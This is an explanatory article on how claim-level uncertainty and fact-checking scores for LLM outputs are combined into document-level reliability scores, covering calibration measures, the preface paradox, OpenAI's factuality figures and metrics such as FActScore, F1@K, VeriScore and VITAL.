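# Combining uncertainty about individual claims into a reliability score for a whole document

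## Claims, claim scores and document scores

Large language models write biographies, summaries and research reports that contain many factual statements. Some of those statements are usually wrong, and the wrong ones read as fluently as the rest. Researchers have built software that estimates how likely each statement is to be correct. A further step combines these estimates into one reliability score for the whole text.

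A document is any long generated text that makes several claims, such as a chatbot answer or a research report. A claim is a short statement from a document that is true or false on its own. A claim score is an estimate of the probability that one claim is correct. A document score is one number or label for the whole document that software computes from the scores or labels of its claims.

### Why one verdict does not fit a long document

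Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) contrast two questions in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*. A single score is enough for "Who is the author of the novel 1984?", which has a one-sentence answer. "Who is George Orwell?" needs a longer answer, in which some claims may be right and others invented, and a single score for the whole answer cannot show which claims are right.

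For questions with one right answer, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* sorts responses into accurate answers, errors and abstentions, in which the model declines to guess. A biography doesn't fit any one of these categories because it can be accurate about a career, get a date wrong and omit a marriage. The omission leaves nothing in the text for a grader to count as an abstention. The errors can also differ in kind. *DECK* (2026), a classification of model errors tested only on short answers, gives the example of a biography that repeats a common misconception in one claim and makes up obscure dates in others.

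The share of a text graded correct depends on the size of the unit being graded. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash write biographies and graded them against Wikipedia. About 72% of the claims were correct, but only 46% of the sentences. One false claim can make a whole sentence incorrect, although part of the gap may come from opinions, which the researchers removed from the claims but left in the sentences. Responses in the study contained about 25 claims each. At the claim-level error rate, a typical biography would contain around seven false claims, so the label "contains an error" would apply to most biographies and be of little use for distinguishing good ones from bad ones.

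A reader also cannot work out the document-level figure from the claim-level one. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* covers models the company has since replaced. In it, o3 got 12.7% of its claims wrong, and 22.0% of its responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For gpt-5-thinking, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. The response figure counts only major errors, which explains some of the difference between the measures but not why the gap is so much wider for o3 than for gpt-5-thinking.

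### From text to score in three steps

Most methods follow the same pipeline, which Bouchard and colleagues set out as decomposition, scoring and aggregation. Here is a short biography with one deliberate mistake in it:

> George Orwell was an English novelist who served in the police in Burma. He fought in the Spanish Civil War, was shot in the throat and described the war in *Homage to Catalonia*. He published *Nineteen Eighty-Four* in 1948 and died in London in 1950.

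Decomposition splits the text into claims. A language model usually does this, and it also has to replace "he" with "Orwell" so that each claim makes sense alone. The biography yields eight claims. Keeping whole sentences would take less computation, but the last sentence contains three claims, only one of which is false (the novel actually appeared in June 1949), and a single label would mark all three as false.

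The scoring step gives each claim a number. One simple method is to ask the same model the same question ten more times and count how many of the new answers contain the claim. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| Claim | Answers out of ten that contain it | Claim score | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orwell was an English novelist | 9 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Orwell served in the police in Burma | 6 | 0.6 | Yes |
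| Orwell fought in the Spanish Civil War | 9 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Orwell took a bullet in the throat | 6 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Orwell described the war in *Homage to Catalonia* | 9 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Orwell published *Nineteen Eighty-Four* in 1948 | 6 | 0.6 | No |
| Orwell died in London | 9 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Orwell died in 1950 | 9 | 0.9 | Yes |

Aggregation combines the eight claim scores into one document score, for example by taking their average, 0.79, or their minimum, 0.6. Seven of the eight claims are correct, so the biography's factual precision, the true share of correct claims, is 0.875. Under a rule that allows no errors, the biography fails because one claim is wrong. A document score must be designed to estimate either factual precision or whether the document is free of errors.

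Splitting a response into claims and averaging their scores usually works better than scoring the whole text at once, but the gain depends on the model and the subject. Bouchard and colleagues compared the two approaches by measuring how well each score correlated with the share of correct claims (1 is a perfect straight-line relation, 0 is none). For Gemini-2.5-Flash biographies, averaged claim scores reached 0.73 and the best whole-text method 0.59. For GPT-4o-mini biographies, the two were nearly equal, at 0.68 and 0.67, and a whole-text method did best for that model on questions about science and geography. A whole-text score also doesn't show which claims need fixing.

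### Checking and uncertainty estimation

Claim scores come from two sources. One is a checker, either a person or a program, that compares the claim with outside evidence. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) counts a claim as supported if the knowledge source contains at least one passage that clearly backs it, and as not supported otherwise. A claim counted as "not supported" may still be true, for example if it is about an obscure person and the source has no passage that backs it.

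A checker can also give a probability. FACTCORRECTOR's checker starts every claim at 0.5 and retrieves passages that might be relevant, treating those from reliable sources as almost certainly true. A language model then estimates whether each passage implies or contradicts the claim, and the checker combines these relations into a probability that the claim is true. A passage dating *Nineteen Eighty-Four* to June 1949 would lower the probability of the Orwell claim to well below 0.5. If no passage implies or contradicts a claim, its probability stays at 0.5 and the checker labels it unverified.

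An uncertainty estimate uses only the model's own behaviour. Some methods count repeated answers, while others use the probabilities the model gave to its words or ask the model how sure it is. Bakman and colleagues find these estimates attractive because they don't depend on other tools or sources. A company can therefore score a document on a subject for which it has no reference work.

The drawback of scoring claims by consistency is that false claims can score high and true claims can score low. In the invented table, six of the ten new answers repeat the wrong year. If all ten had repeated it, the claim would have scored 1.0 and the method would not have detected the mistake. The Burma claim in the same table is true but scores 0.6, because four of the new answers happened to leave Burma out.

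Researchers usually grade uncertainty estimates against labels from a checker, which they treat as the truth. Bouchard and colleagues got their labels from a language model that compared each claim with the relevant Wikipedia article. Any mistake by the checker then makes the uncertainty method look better or worse than it is.

### Calibration and discrimination

Claim scores are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that about 90% of claims scored 0.9 are correct. Two measures of calibration are common. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on training models to attach a confidence to each claim, uses pᵢ for the confidence in claim *i*, between 0 and 1, and zᵢ for the claim's label, which is 1 if the claim is correct and 0 if it is not.

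The Brier score is the average squared difference between the two:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − zᵢ)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. In the Orwell table, each true claim at 0.9 contributes 0.01, each true claim at 0.6 contributes 0.16, and the false claim contributes 0.36. The total is 0.73, and dividing by the eight claims gives 0.09.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, groups claims with similar scores. It finds the gap in each group between the average score and the share of claims that are true, then averages the gaps, weighted by group size. All five Orwell claims at 0.9 are true, a gap of 0.1. Two of the three at 0.6 are true, a gap of about 0.07. The weighted average is 0.09. Eight claims are far too few to establish calibration. Bouchard and colleagues, by comparison, got 7,972 claims from the biographies that one model wrote for them.

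Discrimination, a separate property, is how well the scores rank true claims above false ones, regardless of their exact values. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, counting a tie as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every true claim scores higher than every false one. The false Orwell claim scores below five of the seven true claims and ties with the other two, so the AUROC is 6/7, or about 0.86.

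Two altered versions of the scores show how far apart these properties can lie.

| Scores for the eight Orwell claims | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the table above (0.9 and 0.6) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| The same scores divided by ten | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 0.875 for every claim | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.50 |

Dividing every claim's score by ten ruins calibration but doesn't change how the claims are ranked. If every claim instead gets the overall success rate as its score, the scores are perfectly calibrated but don't help identify which claims are wrong. Both faults worsen the Brier score, so finding the cause of a middling value also requires a separate measure of calibration or ranking.

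Something very like the second row happens in practice. Bouchard and colleagues tested a method that links claims to the sampled answers containing them and scores each claim by PageRank, a formula for how central a point is in a network. On Gemini-2.5-Flash biographies, its AUROC was 0.77, close to the 0.79 of a simpler method that estimates how strongly the sampled answers imply each claim. But its ECE was 0.71, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method, and its Brier score was 0.70, compared with 0.18. These errors are large because PageRank values add up to 1 across the whole network. Each of the dozens of claims therefore gets a tiny score, and the ECE almost equals the share of claims that are true.

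The better method's Brier score of 0.18 is less impressive than that comparison suggests, because 72% of the claims are correct and a scorer that gave every claim 0.72 would get about 0.20. The method ranks claims usefully, but its scores are still only rough probabilities.

A developer with labelled claims can often repair poor calibration by fitting a curve from raw scores to observed frequencies, but scores whose scale shifts from one document to the next are harder to repair. Such scores can rank claims well and still rank documents poorly. When Bouchard and colleagues averaged claim scores over each biography, PageRank's correlation with the true share of correct claims was 0.51 for Gemini-2.5-Flash, against 0.73 for the simpler method. For Llama-4 it was 0.05 against 0.70, although the claim-level AUROCs were 0.73 and 0.79. This is probably because the size of the network determines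 the size of the scores, so a PageRank average reflects how many claims the sampled answers contain as well as how reliable they are.

### Who uses a document score

A reader usually has one document and has to decide whether to act on it. A score that only ranks documents doesn't help, because the reader has nothing to compare this one with. The score has to be meaningful by itself, so it must be well calibrated. Even a well-calibrated score of 0.9 may mislead a reader who needs a single fact, if the model got that fact wrong.

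An editor who intends to correct the text needs the document score mainly to judge how much work that will take. If the claim scores are calibrated, the editor can estimate the number of false claims by subtracting each score from one and adding up the results. For the Orwell claims, this gives an estimate of 1.7, while the actual number is one. The editor then works through the claims, starting with the lowest-scoring.

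An organisation that produces thousands of documents may use software to choose which ones human reviewers read. If the reviewers can read fifty a day, the software only has to rank the worst fifty first, and poor calibration does no harm. The choice of score also depends on how much harm a missed error would do. Bouchard and colleagues found that the minimum claim score tracked the share of correct claims less closely than the average score did, but they note that the minimum may suit high-risk uses, where catching any doubtful claim matters more than judging overall quality.

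Many routing systems will instead use a fixed threshold and send every document below it to a person. Someone has to choose that threshold using labelled examples, and it may not work as well on other kinds of material. Bakman and colleagues tested this on short answers by setting thresholds to catch a target share of wrong answers, then measuring the gap between that target and the share actually caught. One method they tested asks the model whether its answer is true. With Llama-3-8B, a small model, answering trivia questions, this method's average gap was 0.035 when the threshold came from other trivia questions and 0.255 when it came from school mathematics problems. For claims in longer responses, Bouchard and colleagues found much smaller losses when they moved thresholds between biographies and answers about science and geography, but these tasks are far more alike than trivia and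 school mathematics. An organisation that starts handling a different kind of document would need to label new examples and set the threshold again.

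## What one number for a document can mean

A document score can estimate either factual precision, which is the share of claims that are true, or the chance that the document is free of errors. If reports with 40 claims each score 0.9, they contain about four false claims each if the score measures precision, but only about one report in ten contains a false claim if it measures the chance of no errors. Anyone who sets a threshold has to know which quantity the software estimates.

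### Five quantities and their formulas

In the formulas below, n is the number of claims and pᵢ is the probability that claim *i* is correct. A calibrated claim score can serve as pᵢ.

| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Expected factual precision | (1/n) × Σ pᵢ |
| Expected number of false claims | Σ (1 − pᵢ) |
| Any-error probability | 1 − Π pᵢ |
| Probability of a serious error | 1 − Π (1 − sᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) |
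| Expected loss | Σ cᵢ(1 − pᵢ) |

The symbol Σ means the sum over all claims, and Π means the product over all claims. In the fourth row, sᵢ is the probability that claim *i*, if false, is a serious error. In the last row, cᵢ is the average loss if claim *i* is false, in money or any other unit.

The two formulas that multiply hold only if the claims are independent, meaning that finding one claim false doesn't change the probability that another is false. Claims in the same document are often dependent, which can change both probabilities a lot. The three formulas that add don't need this assumption, because averages add up whether or not the claims are related.

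### A report with 40 claims

A report with 40 independent claims, each with a 2% chance of being false, has an expected factual precision of 98%. This is an average over many such reports. No single report can have a precision of exactly 98%, because 98% of 40 claims is 39.2. The expected number of false claims is 40 × 0.02, or 0.8.

The report is free of errors only if all 40 claims are correct, which has a probability of 0.98^40, or about 45%. The probability of at least one error is therefore about 55%. Most such reports with an error have just one. Of all such reports, 36% contain one false claim, 14% contain two and 5% contain three or more.

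If a quarter of false claims are serious (a wrong drug dose, for example, rather than a wrong publication year), each claim has a 0.5% chance of being a serious error. The chance that the report contains at least one is then 1 − 0.995^40, or about 18%.

Calculating expected loss also requires the cost of each kind of error. If a serious error costs $1,000 and a minor one $20 (both figures are invented), and a quarter of false claims are serious errors, a false claim costs $265 on average. With 0.8 false claims expected, the expected loss is $212.

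Nearly all of that loss comes from serious errors, so it matters whether they can be located in advance. Suppose ten of the 40 claims give drug doses, where any error is serious, and the other thirty are background. The expected loss is still $212. A reviewer who checks and corrects the ten doses reduces it to $12, but the any-error probability falls only from 55% to 45%. A manager who tracked only that probability would think the review had achieved little.

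Adding up the losses from individual errors makes sense when each error causes separate damage. Sometimes the first error causes nearly all the damage. For example, a court may penalise a lawyer for a brief that cites one invented case, and a second invented case may make little difference. The expected loss is then roughly a fixed loss multiplied by the probability that the document contains at least one error.

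### How length changes the figures

The next table keeps the same error rate and costs and changes only the number of claims.

| Quantity | 10 claims | 40 claims | 200 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected factual precision | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Expected number of false claims | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Any-error probability | 18% | 55% | 98% |
| Probability of a serious error | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| Expected loss | $53 | $212 | $1,060 |

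Only expected precision does not change with a document's length. A short text and a long one can have the same precision but very different chances of being error-free. To bring the probability of at least one error down to 5%, a model's error rate would have to be no more than about one claim in 780 for a 40-claim report and about one in 3,900 for a 200-claim report.

As with the Gemini biographies, a measure of whether a document contains any error hardly separates good long documents from bad ones. If the error rate in the 200-claim report doubled from 2% to 4%, the expected number of false claims would rise from four to eight, but the probability of at least one error would rise only from 98% to just under 100%.

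Precision has a different weakness, because a writer can raise it by padding the document. Adding 40 trivially true claims to the 40-claim report raises its expected precision to 99%, but the expected number of false claims stays at 0.8 and the probability of at least one error stays at 55%. Some published metrics give important claims more weight, which limits the benefit of padding.

The any-error probability depends on how risk is spread across the claims, so it can't be calculated from the precision and the number of claims alone. In the example, every claim has the same 2% risk. If 39 claims were certainly true and the last had an 80% chance of being false, the expected precision would still be 98%, but the any-error probability would be 80%. For 40 independent claims with an average risk of 2%, the lowest possible value is 55%, which occurs when the risk is spread evenly. Software that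 reports an any-error probability has to compute it from the individual claim scores rather than their average.

### Which decision each quantity serves

Expected precision suits a reader who wants an overview and can tolerate a few mistakes. It is also the fairer way to compare the accuracy of two models that write at different lengths. An editor planning corrections needs the expected number of false claims.

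The probability that a document contains any error matters when one mistake spoils the whole document. This can happen in a mathematical proof, since its conclusion may depend on every step. Few documents are like this, and a hospital approving a patient leaflet would care more about the probability of a serious error. The hospital would first have to define "serious", and two reviewers may define it differently.

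Expected loss helps an organisation decide whether a check is worth its price. If checking a claim costs $4, the check is worthwhile for each drug dose in the example, where the expected loss is $20, but not for each background claim, where it is 40 cents. The cost of an error is usually the hardest of these numbers to obtain, but rough guesses may be enough when, as here, one kind of error costs fifty times as much as another.

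### The preface paradox

Every claim in a report can be very likely to be true even though the report probably contains an error. The logician David Makinson described a similar situation in 1965 as the paradox of the preface. A scholar has checked every statement in a book and believes each one, but takes responsibility in the preface for any remaining mistakes, knowing from experience that there probably are some. Each of these beliefs seems reasonable, yet they can't all be true, because if every statement is correct, no mistakes remain.

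If a book makes 5,000 independent statements and its author is 99.9% sure of each, the chance that all of them are correct is 0.999^5000, which is under 1%. The author should then be more than 99% sure that the book contains a mistake.

Philosophers disagree about what to give up. Some reject the principle that a person who reasonably believes several statements should also believe that all of them are true. The author can then keep every belief, but people rely on this principle whenever they draw a conclusion from several premises. Others keep the principle and deny that the author should believe every statement in the book, since being nearly sure is not enough for belief. On that view, people believe very little of what they read, even in a carefully checked book. The author could instead give up the belief, stated in the preface, that the book contains an error, but would then have to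 think the book flawless, against all experience.

Another reply is to replace belief with degrees of belief. The author can be 99.9% sure of each statement and less than 1% sure that all of them are true without contradiction, because many small risks add up to a large one. Critics answer that people still have to decide what to assert, and that any cut-off for how sure they must be brings the paradox back.

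Degrees of belief are the natural choice for a document score, since claim scores are already probabilities. The difficulty arises again when software turns the scores into labels. With a 95% cut-off, it would label all 40 claims in the example "reliable", yet it could correctly label the report "probably contains an error". Designers who show both labels need to explain how both can be correct, because readers sometimes misinterpret even a plain percentage.

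### OpenAI's figures for GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the company's testing of the model, describes how OpenAI measured its claim-level and response-level error rates for the August 2025 launch. OpenAI used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, and a grading model with web access checked the answers for factual errors. The first three columns of figures below come from OpenAI's factuality chart, and the last is calculated from them.

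| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response | Responses with any error, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 29% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 70% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 66% |

gpt-5-thinking averages 7.2 correct claims per response, and 95.5% of its claims are correct, so an average response has 7.2 / 0.955, or about 7.5, claims. If every response had that many claims and the errors were independent, 1 − 0.955^7.5, or about 29%, of responses would contain an error. The same calculation for o3 gives 8.8 claims per response and an error in about 70% of responses.

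The observed figures are far lower. Errors clustering in a few bad responses could explain the gap, but there are two other possible explanations.

One possible explanation is that the response figure leaves out minor errors. If this were the whole explanation, about 14% of the false claims from gpt-5-thinking and 22% of those from o3 would have to be major, and neither share is implausible.

Responses also vary in length, since some ChatGPT prompts call for no facts and others call for dozens. As an extreme case, suppose a quarter of responses had 30 claims and the rest had none. The average would still be 7.5 claims, but if each claim independently had a 4.5% chance of being wrong, only about 19% of responses would contain an error, not 29%.

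Clustering alone could also account for the gap. The gpt-5-thinking figures imply about 0.34 false claims per response. If all of them fell in 4.8% of responses, those responses would average about seven false claims each. That would be extreme clustering, but the published averages don't rule it out.

Severity, length and dependence probably all contribute to the gap. One gap isn't enough to estimate three unknown effects, so the figures can't show how strongly errors depend on one another. OpenAI would have to publish the number of claims, minor errors and major errors in each response before anyone could separate the effects.

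The unit of measurement can change which model looks better. o3 had a slightly lower claim error rate than GPT-4o, but more of its responses contained a major error, perhaps partly because it made more claims per response. Both differences are small enough to be noise. The difference between gpt-5-thinking and o3 is much clearer, as gpt-5-thinking made 65% fewer incorrect claims and gave 78% fewer responses containing a major error.

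All these rates also depend on the grading model. When OpenAI asked people to judge the same claims, they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did. Even so, a 25% disagreement rate is large compared with an error rate of 4.5%.

### What OpenAI has reported since

OpenAI later began publishing figures that count a response as wrong if it contains any error. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that 93.9% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's ChatGPT answers had no errors with search and 88.0% had none without it, so 6.1% and 12.0% had at least one. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, reports a hallucination rate below 1% for the model with browsing in five subject areas, including law, finance and news. OpenAI had earlier defined that rate as the share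 of claims with an error. The two results cover different sets of prompts and don't conflict, but either one alone would give a reader a very different impression of the model.

In 2026 OpenAI turned to harder prompts, mainly conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. In March it reported that on such prompts GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, while its responses were only 18% less likely to contain an error. The gap was larger for GPT-5.5. OpenAI found that this model's claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.5's tendency to make more claims per response.

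The arithmetic supports that explanation if "23% more likely to be factually correct" means 23% fewer false claims. (Taken literally, it would mean that at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct.) If errors are independent, GPT-5.5 would have to make roughly a quarter more claims per response for the any-error rate to fall by only 3%. Users would then get more correct information from each answer, with almost the same chance of a mistake.

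Longer responses might also explain the GPT-5.4 result, but OpenAI's length figures for that model conflict. On HealthBench, a test made up of health conversations, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports an average answer of 3,311 characters for GPT-5.4 and 2,676 for GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports 2,275 for GPT-5.4 and 2,645 for GPT-5.2. OpenAI updated its version of the test between the two reports.

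For its faster models, OpenAI continued to measure both the share of claims with an error and the share of responses with at least one. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) applies both measures to three sets of difficult prompts: fact-heavy conversations, conversations in which users had flagged errors, and medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.5 Instant improved significantly on GPT-5.3 Instant in all three sets, particularly on the medical, legal and financial questions.

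For the hallucination section of the GPT-5.6 card, from July 2026, OpenAI measured how often a response to a flagged conversation contained any error and how often it repeated the error the user had flagged. The section has no claim-level rate. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, made "slightly fewer" errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated flagged errors significantly less often.

Shorter answers might account for the fall in the any-error rate. On HealthBench, Sol's answers were about 24% shorter than GPT-5.5's. If Sol's answers to the flagged conversations were shorter by a similar amount, the any-error rate would have fallen even if each claim was no more accurate. The repeat rate depends less on length because it concerns one known error, although a model can also avoid that error by leaving the subject out.

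OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses the same two measures. Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat flagged ones, with the largest gains at very low reasoning settings. Answer length is less likely to explain the difference here, because the two models' HealthBench answers were almost the same length, at 1,760 and 1,764 characters.

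OpenAI warns that error rates should be much higher on flagged conversations than in ordinary use, because the conversations were selected for an earlier model's failures. This selection may also exaggerate a new model's improvement over an older one, if the older model made some of the errors that users flagged. The any-error rates in these two cards are therefore better evidence of progress from one model to the next than of the chance that an ordinary ChatGPT answer contains a mistake.

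## Metrics that grade long answers claim by claim

Outside the AI companies, researchers mostly grade long answers with published metrics that anyone can run. For each metric, a checker labels each claim in a list as supported or not supported, and a formula turns the labels into a grade. The metrics differ in which claims they count, how much weight they give each claim and whether they penalize an answer for leaving things out. Checkers make mistakes, which carry over into every grade.

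### FActScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) set the pattern in *FActScore*, which grades an answer by its factual precision. If an answer makes C claims and a trusted source, such as Wikipedia, supports S of them:

Precision = S / C

A model's FActScore is its average precision over all the prompts it answers. Each answer counts equally, whatever its length. If the source supports 9 of 10 claims in one biography and 20 of 40 in another, the FActScore is 70%, the average of 90% and 50%, although the source supports only 29 of the 50 claims, or 58%.

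The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that the source doesn't contradict or repeat itself, and that every claim matters equally. Biographies checked against Wikipedia roughly satisfy the first two assumptions. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the metric, keeps all three, but several newer metrics drop the third.

Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers to split each biography into claims and label them, which cost about $4 per biography. PerplexityAI, which searched the web, scored 71.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the older InstructGPT 42.5%.

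These scores depend on how irrelevant claims are counted. The freelancers could also label a claim irrelevant if it had nothing to do with the request or built on an earlier false claim. In the published scores, irrelevant claims count as failures. PerplexityAI often copied off-topic search results, and it had more irrelevant claims than unsupported ones. Leaving out the irrelevant claims would raise its score to about 85% and ChatGPT's to about 65%.

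FActScore excludes refusals, so a model can raise its score by refusing difficult requests. ChatGPT declined to answer 14% of the prompts and would have scored 50% if each refusal had counted as zero. A model can also raise its score by writing less. An answer consisting only of "George Orwell was a writer" would score 100%. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their metric measures precision and not recall, the share of relevant facts that an answer includes.

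### F1@K and the choice of K

SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search, so that it could grade answers on many more subjects. It sends five search queries for each claim, according to *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025). Wei and colleagues also added a measure of recall. The person running the metric chooses a number K, and an answer with at least K supported claims gets full marks for recall:

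Recall at K = S / K, up to a maximum of 1

The final grade, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two:

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer with no supported claims scores 0. This version of recall depends only on the number of supported claims, so thirty true claims about Orwell's schooldays would earn full recall at K = 30, even if the answer never mentioned his novels.

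The choice of K can decide which of two answers scores higher. Suppose a short answer makes 20 claims, 19 of them supported, and a long answer makes 60 claims, 45 of them supported. Their precisions are 95% and 75%.

| K | Short answer | Long answer | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.97 | 0.86 | Short |
| 21 | 0.93 | 0.86 | Short |
| 26 | 0.83 | 0.86 | Long |
| 32 | 0.73 | 0.86 | Long |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.56 | Long |

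All five values come from published work. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) used the first four in *VERISCORE*: 11 for prompts that people had typed into ChatGPT, 21 for history questions, 26 for biographies and 32 for LongFact, a set of prompts on 38 topics. *FactAlign* (2024) used 100, also on LongFact prompts. The two answers swap rank between K = 24 and K = 25, so the short answer would score higher than the long one as a reply to a history question but lower as a biography.

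Either order is reasonable. Someone who plans to repeat the answer in public would probably prefer one false claim to fifteen, while someone collecting leads to check might prefer 45 supported claims to 19. Choosing K means choosing between these preferences, so a published score means little unless K is reported with it.

Many researchers set K to a median from the models they are comparing instead of choosing it by hand. Song et al. and Carnerero-Cano et al. use the median number of claims per answer. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims, which is lower if the models make many errors. Either way, K depends on which models are compared. Adding a few models that write long answers would raise K and could reverse the order of two other models whose answers had not changed.

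Song and colleagues warn that F1@K favours longer outputs. They tested two versions of GPT-3.5. The version that wrote about 16 sentences per answer scored 56.0 on average, and the one that wrote about 9 scored 43.5. They attribute the gap to recall.

While an answer has fewer than K supported claims, F1@K simplifies to 2S / (C + K). Adding a claim then raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being supported is greater than S / (C + K), which is half the current score. At K = 32 the short answer scores 0.73, so adding a claim with a 40% chance of being supported would raise its expected score. Training a model to maximise F1@K would therefore teach it to include claims that are more likely to be false than true, until it had K supported ones.

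### VeriScore and claims that nobody can check

FActScore and SAFE are meant to check everything in an answer. This works for biographies, but answers to everyday questions also contain advice, comparisons and opinions. Song and colleagues give the example of an explanation that compares betacyanin, a plant pigment, to a superhero's cape. No source will support that statement. If 18 of an answer's 20 checkable claims are supported, adding five such remarks lowers its precision from 90% to 72% without adding any false information.

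VeriScore keeps the F1@K formula but changes which claims it scores. It extracts only verifiable claims, skipping advice, fiction and opinion. Each claim describes one event or state and includes any details of time and place needed to identify it. The extracting model reads each sentence together with its neighbours so that it can replace pronouns with names.

Song and colleagues asked three annotators to compare VeriScore's claim lists with SAFE's for 120 texts. The annotators preferred VeriScore's list in 334 of 360 judgments. They complained that SAFE extracted statements such as "3.2 is a number" and split one remark about Longwood House, a museum, into four overlapping claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. If all claims are weighted equally, that one remark counts four times.

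The share of a text that VeriScore grades varies widely. GPT-4's continuations of non-fiction books contained 2.3 verifiable claims per sentence, and its short stories contained almost none. If an answer is mostly advice, VeriScore may grade only a few background facts and not the advice, which the reader is more likely to act on.

VeriScore remains in use. *Only Say What You Know* adopts it as its main metric, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

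### Weights for important claims

Counting all claims equally can hide an important error. A model asked how many planets the solar system has might answer "nine" and then correctly name and describe all eight. Its precision would be high even though it got the question wrong. Three recent metrics give important claims more weight, and each uses a different method to identify them.

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) leave the decision to a language model in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*. GPT-4o reads the question and the list of claims, and labels each claim vital, okay or less important for answering the question, whether or not it is true. The researchers' metric, VITAL, then ignores everything except the vital claims:

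VITAL precision = supported vital claims / all vital claims

To test it, they had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions in a paragraph each and produce two altered copies of every answer. One copy left out the most important piece of information, and the other made it false. For example, in an answer about which tribe the Native American leader Geronimo belonged to, the false copy changed "Apache" to "Sioux". The next table gives the averages for questions with a single right answer.

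| Metric | Original answer | Key fact removed | Key fact made false |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| VITAL precision | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| VITAL recall | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |

Making the key fact false lowered FActScore by 6 points and VITAL precision by 24. Most of that difference comes from the number of claims each metric counts. The original answers averaged about 22 claims, of which about four were vital, so one error lowers FActScore by roughly 5 points and VITAL precision by 23. For open-ended requests such as biographies, GPT-4o labelled about 11 claims per answer vital, and VITAL precision fell by only 7 points. The metric is useful when a few claims are clearly central to the question, but much less so when almost everything in the answer seems important.

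Removing the key fact from an answer hardly changed either precision score, because precision measures only what the answer contains. VITAL recall, which compares the answer with a list of vital facts from reference documents, fell by almost half.

Wanner and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that flags an answer if any vital claim is unsupported. This is close to the probability of a serious error, with "vital" in place of "serious". For single-answer questions, the rule flagged 90% of the answers with a falsified key fact, but also 45% of the unaltered originals. Some of the originals probably contained errors, but a reviewer relying on the flag would still have to read nearly half of them.

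In this test, GPT-4o wrote the answers, planted the errors and judged how important each claim was. Another model's natural mistakes may be harder to catch. The researchers also considered weighting each claim by its rank, but they leave open how to set the weights and suggest that this would require evidence of what users prefer.

Ning, Lin and colleagues (2025) take their weights from agreement between models in *MAD-Fact*. Three strong models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3 Opus) answer the same question, and the software merges their claims into one pool. A claim that all three models make gets a weight of 4, a claim that two make gets 3, and a claim that only one makes gets 2. The researchers call this structure a pyramid, because they expect few claims at the top and many at the bottom. The weights then go into both halves of the score:

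Weighted precision = weight of supported claims / weight of all claims in the answer

Weighted recall = weight of supported claims / (γ × weight of all claims in the pool), up to a maximum of 1

Because the pool may contain padding, the setting γ determines how much of it an answer must cover to get full recall. At γ = 0.8, the answer must cover 80% of the pool by weight.

Recall strongly affected the rankings. On 250 LongFact prompts, GPT-3.5-Turbo had the highest weighted precision of nine models, at 0.91, but the lowest combined score because it covered little of the pool. GPT-4-Turbo had the highest combined score, with a precision of 0.88.

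Ning and colleagues compared the combined score with two people's ratings of the models' answers to 50 questions. The correlation was 0.70, with a p-value of 0.036. That p-value is what one would expect from nine data points, one for each model; with 50 it would be far smaller. The result therefore suggests that the metric ranks models roughly as people do, but it isn't evidence that the metric can rank individual answers. The test also can't show whether the weights helped, because it compared only the weighted score with the ratings.

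The weighting can also go wrong when a claim is false. In one of the researchers' examples, a model is asked about China's largest ethnic minority and answers "the Han" instead of the Zhuang. A strong model is unlikely to make that claim, so if the software looks for the same claim in the pool, it will find no match and give the error a low weight, although it is the worst mistake the answer could contain. The weighting works as intended only if the software matches a false claim to the corresponding true one. A misconception shared by all three strong models would cause the opposite problem by entering the pool with the highest weight.

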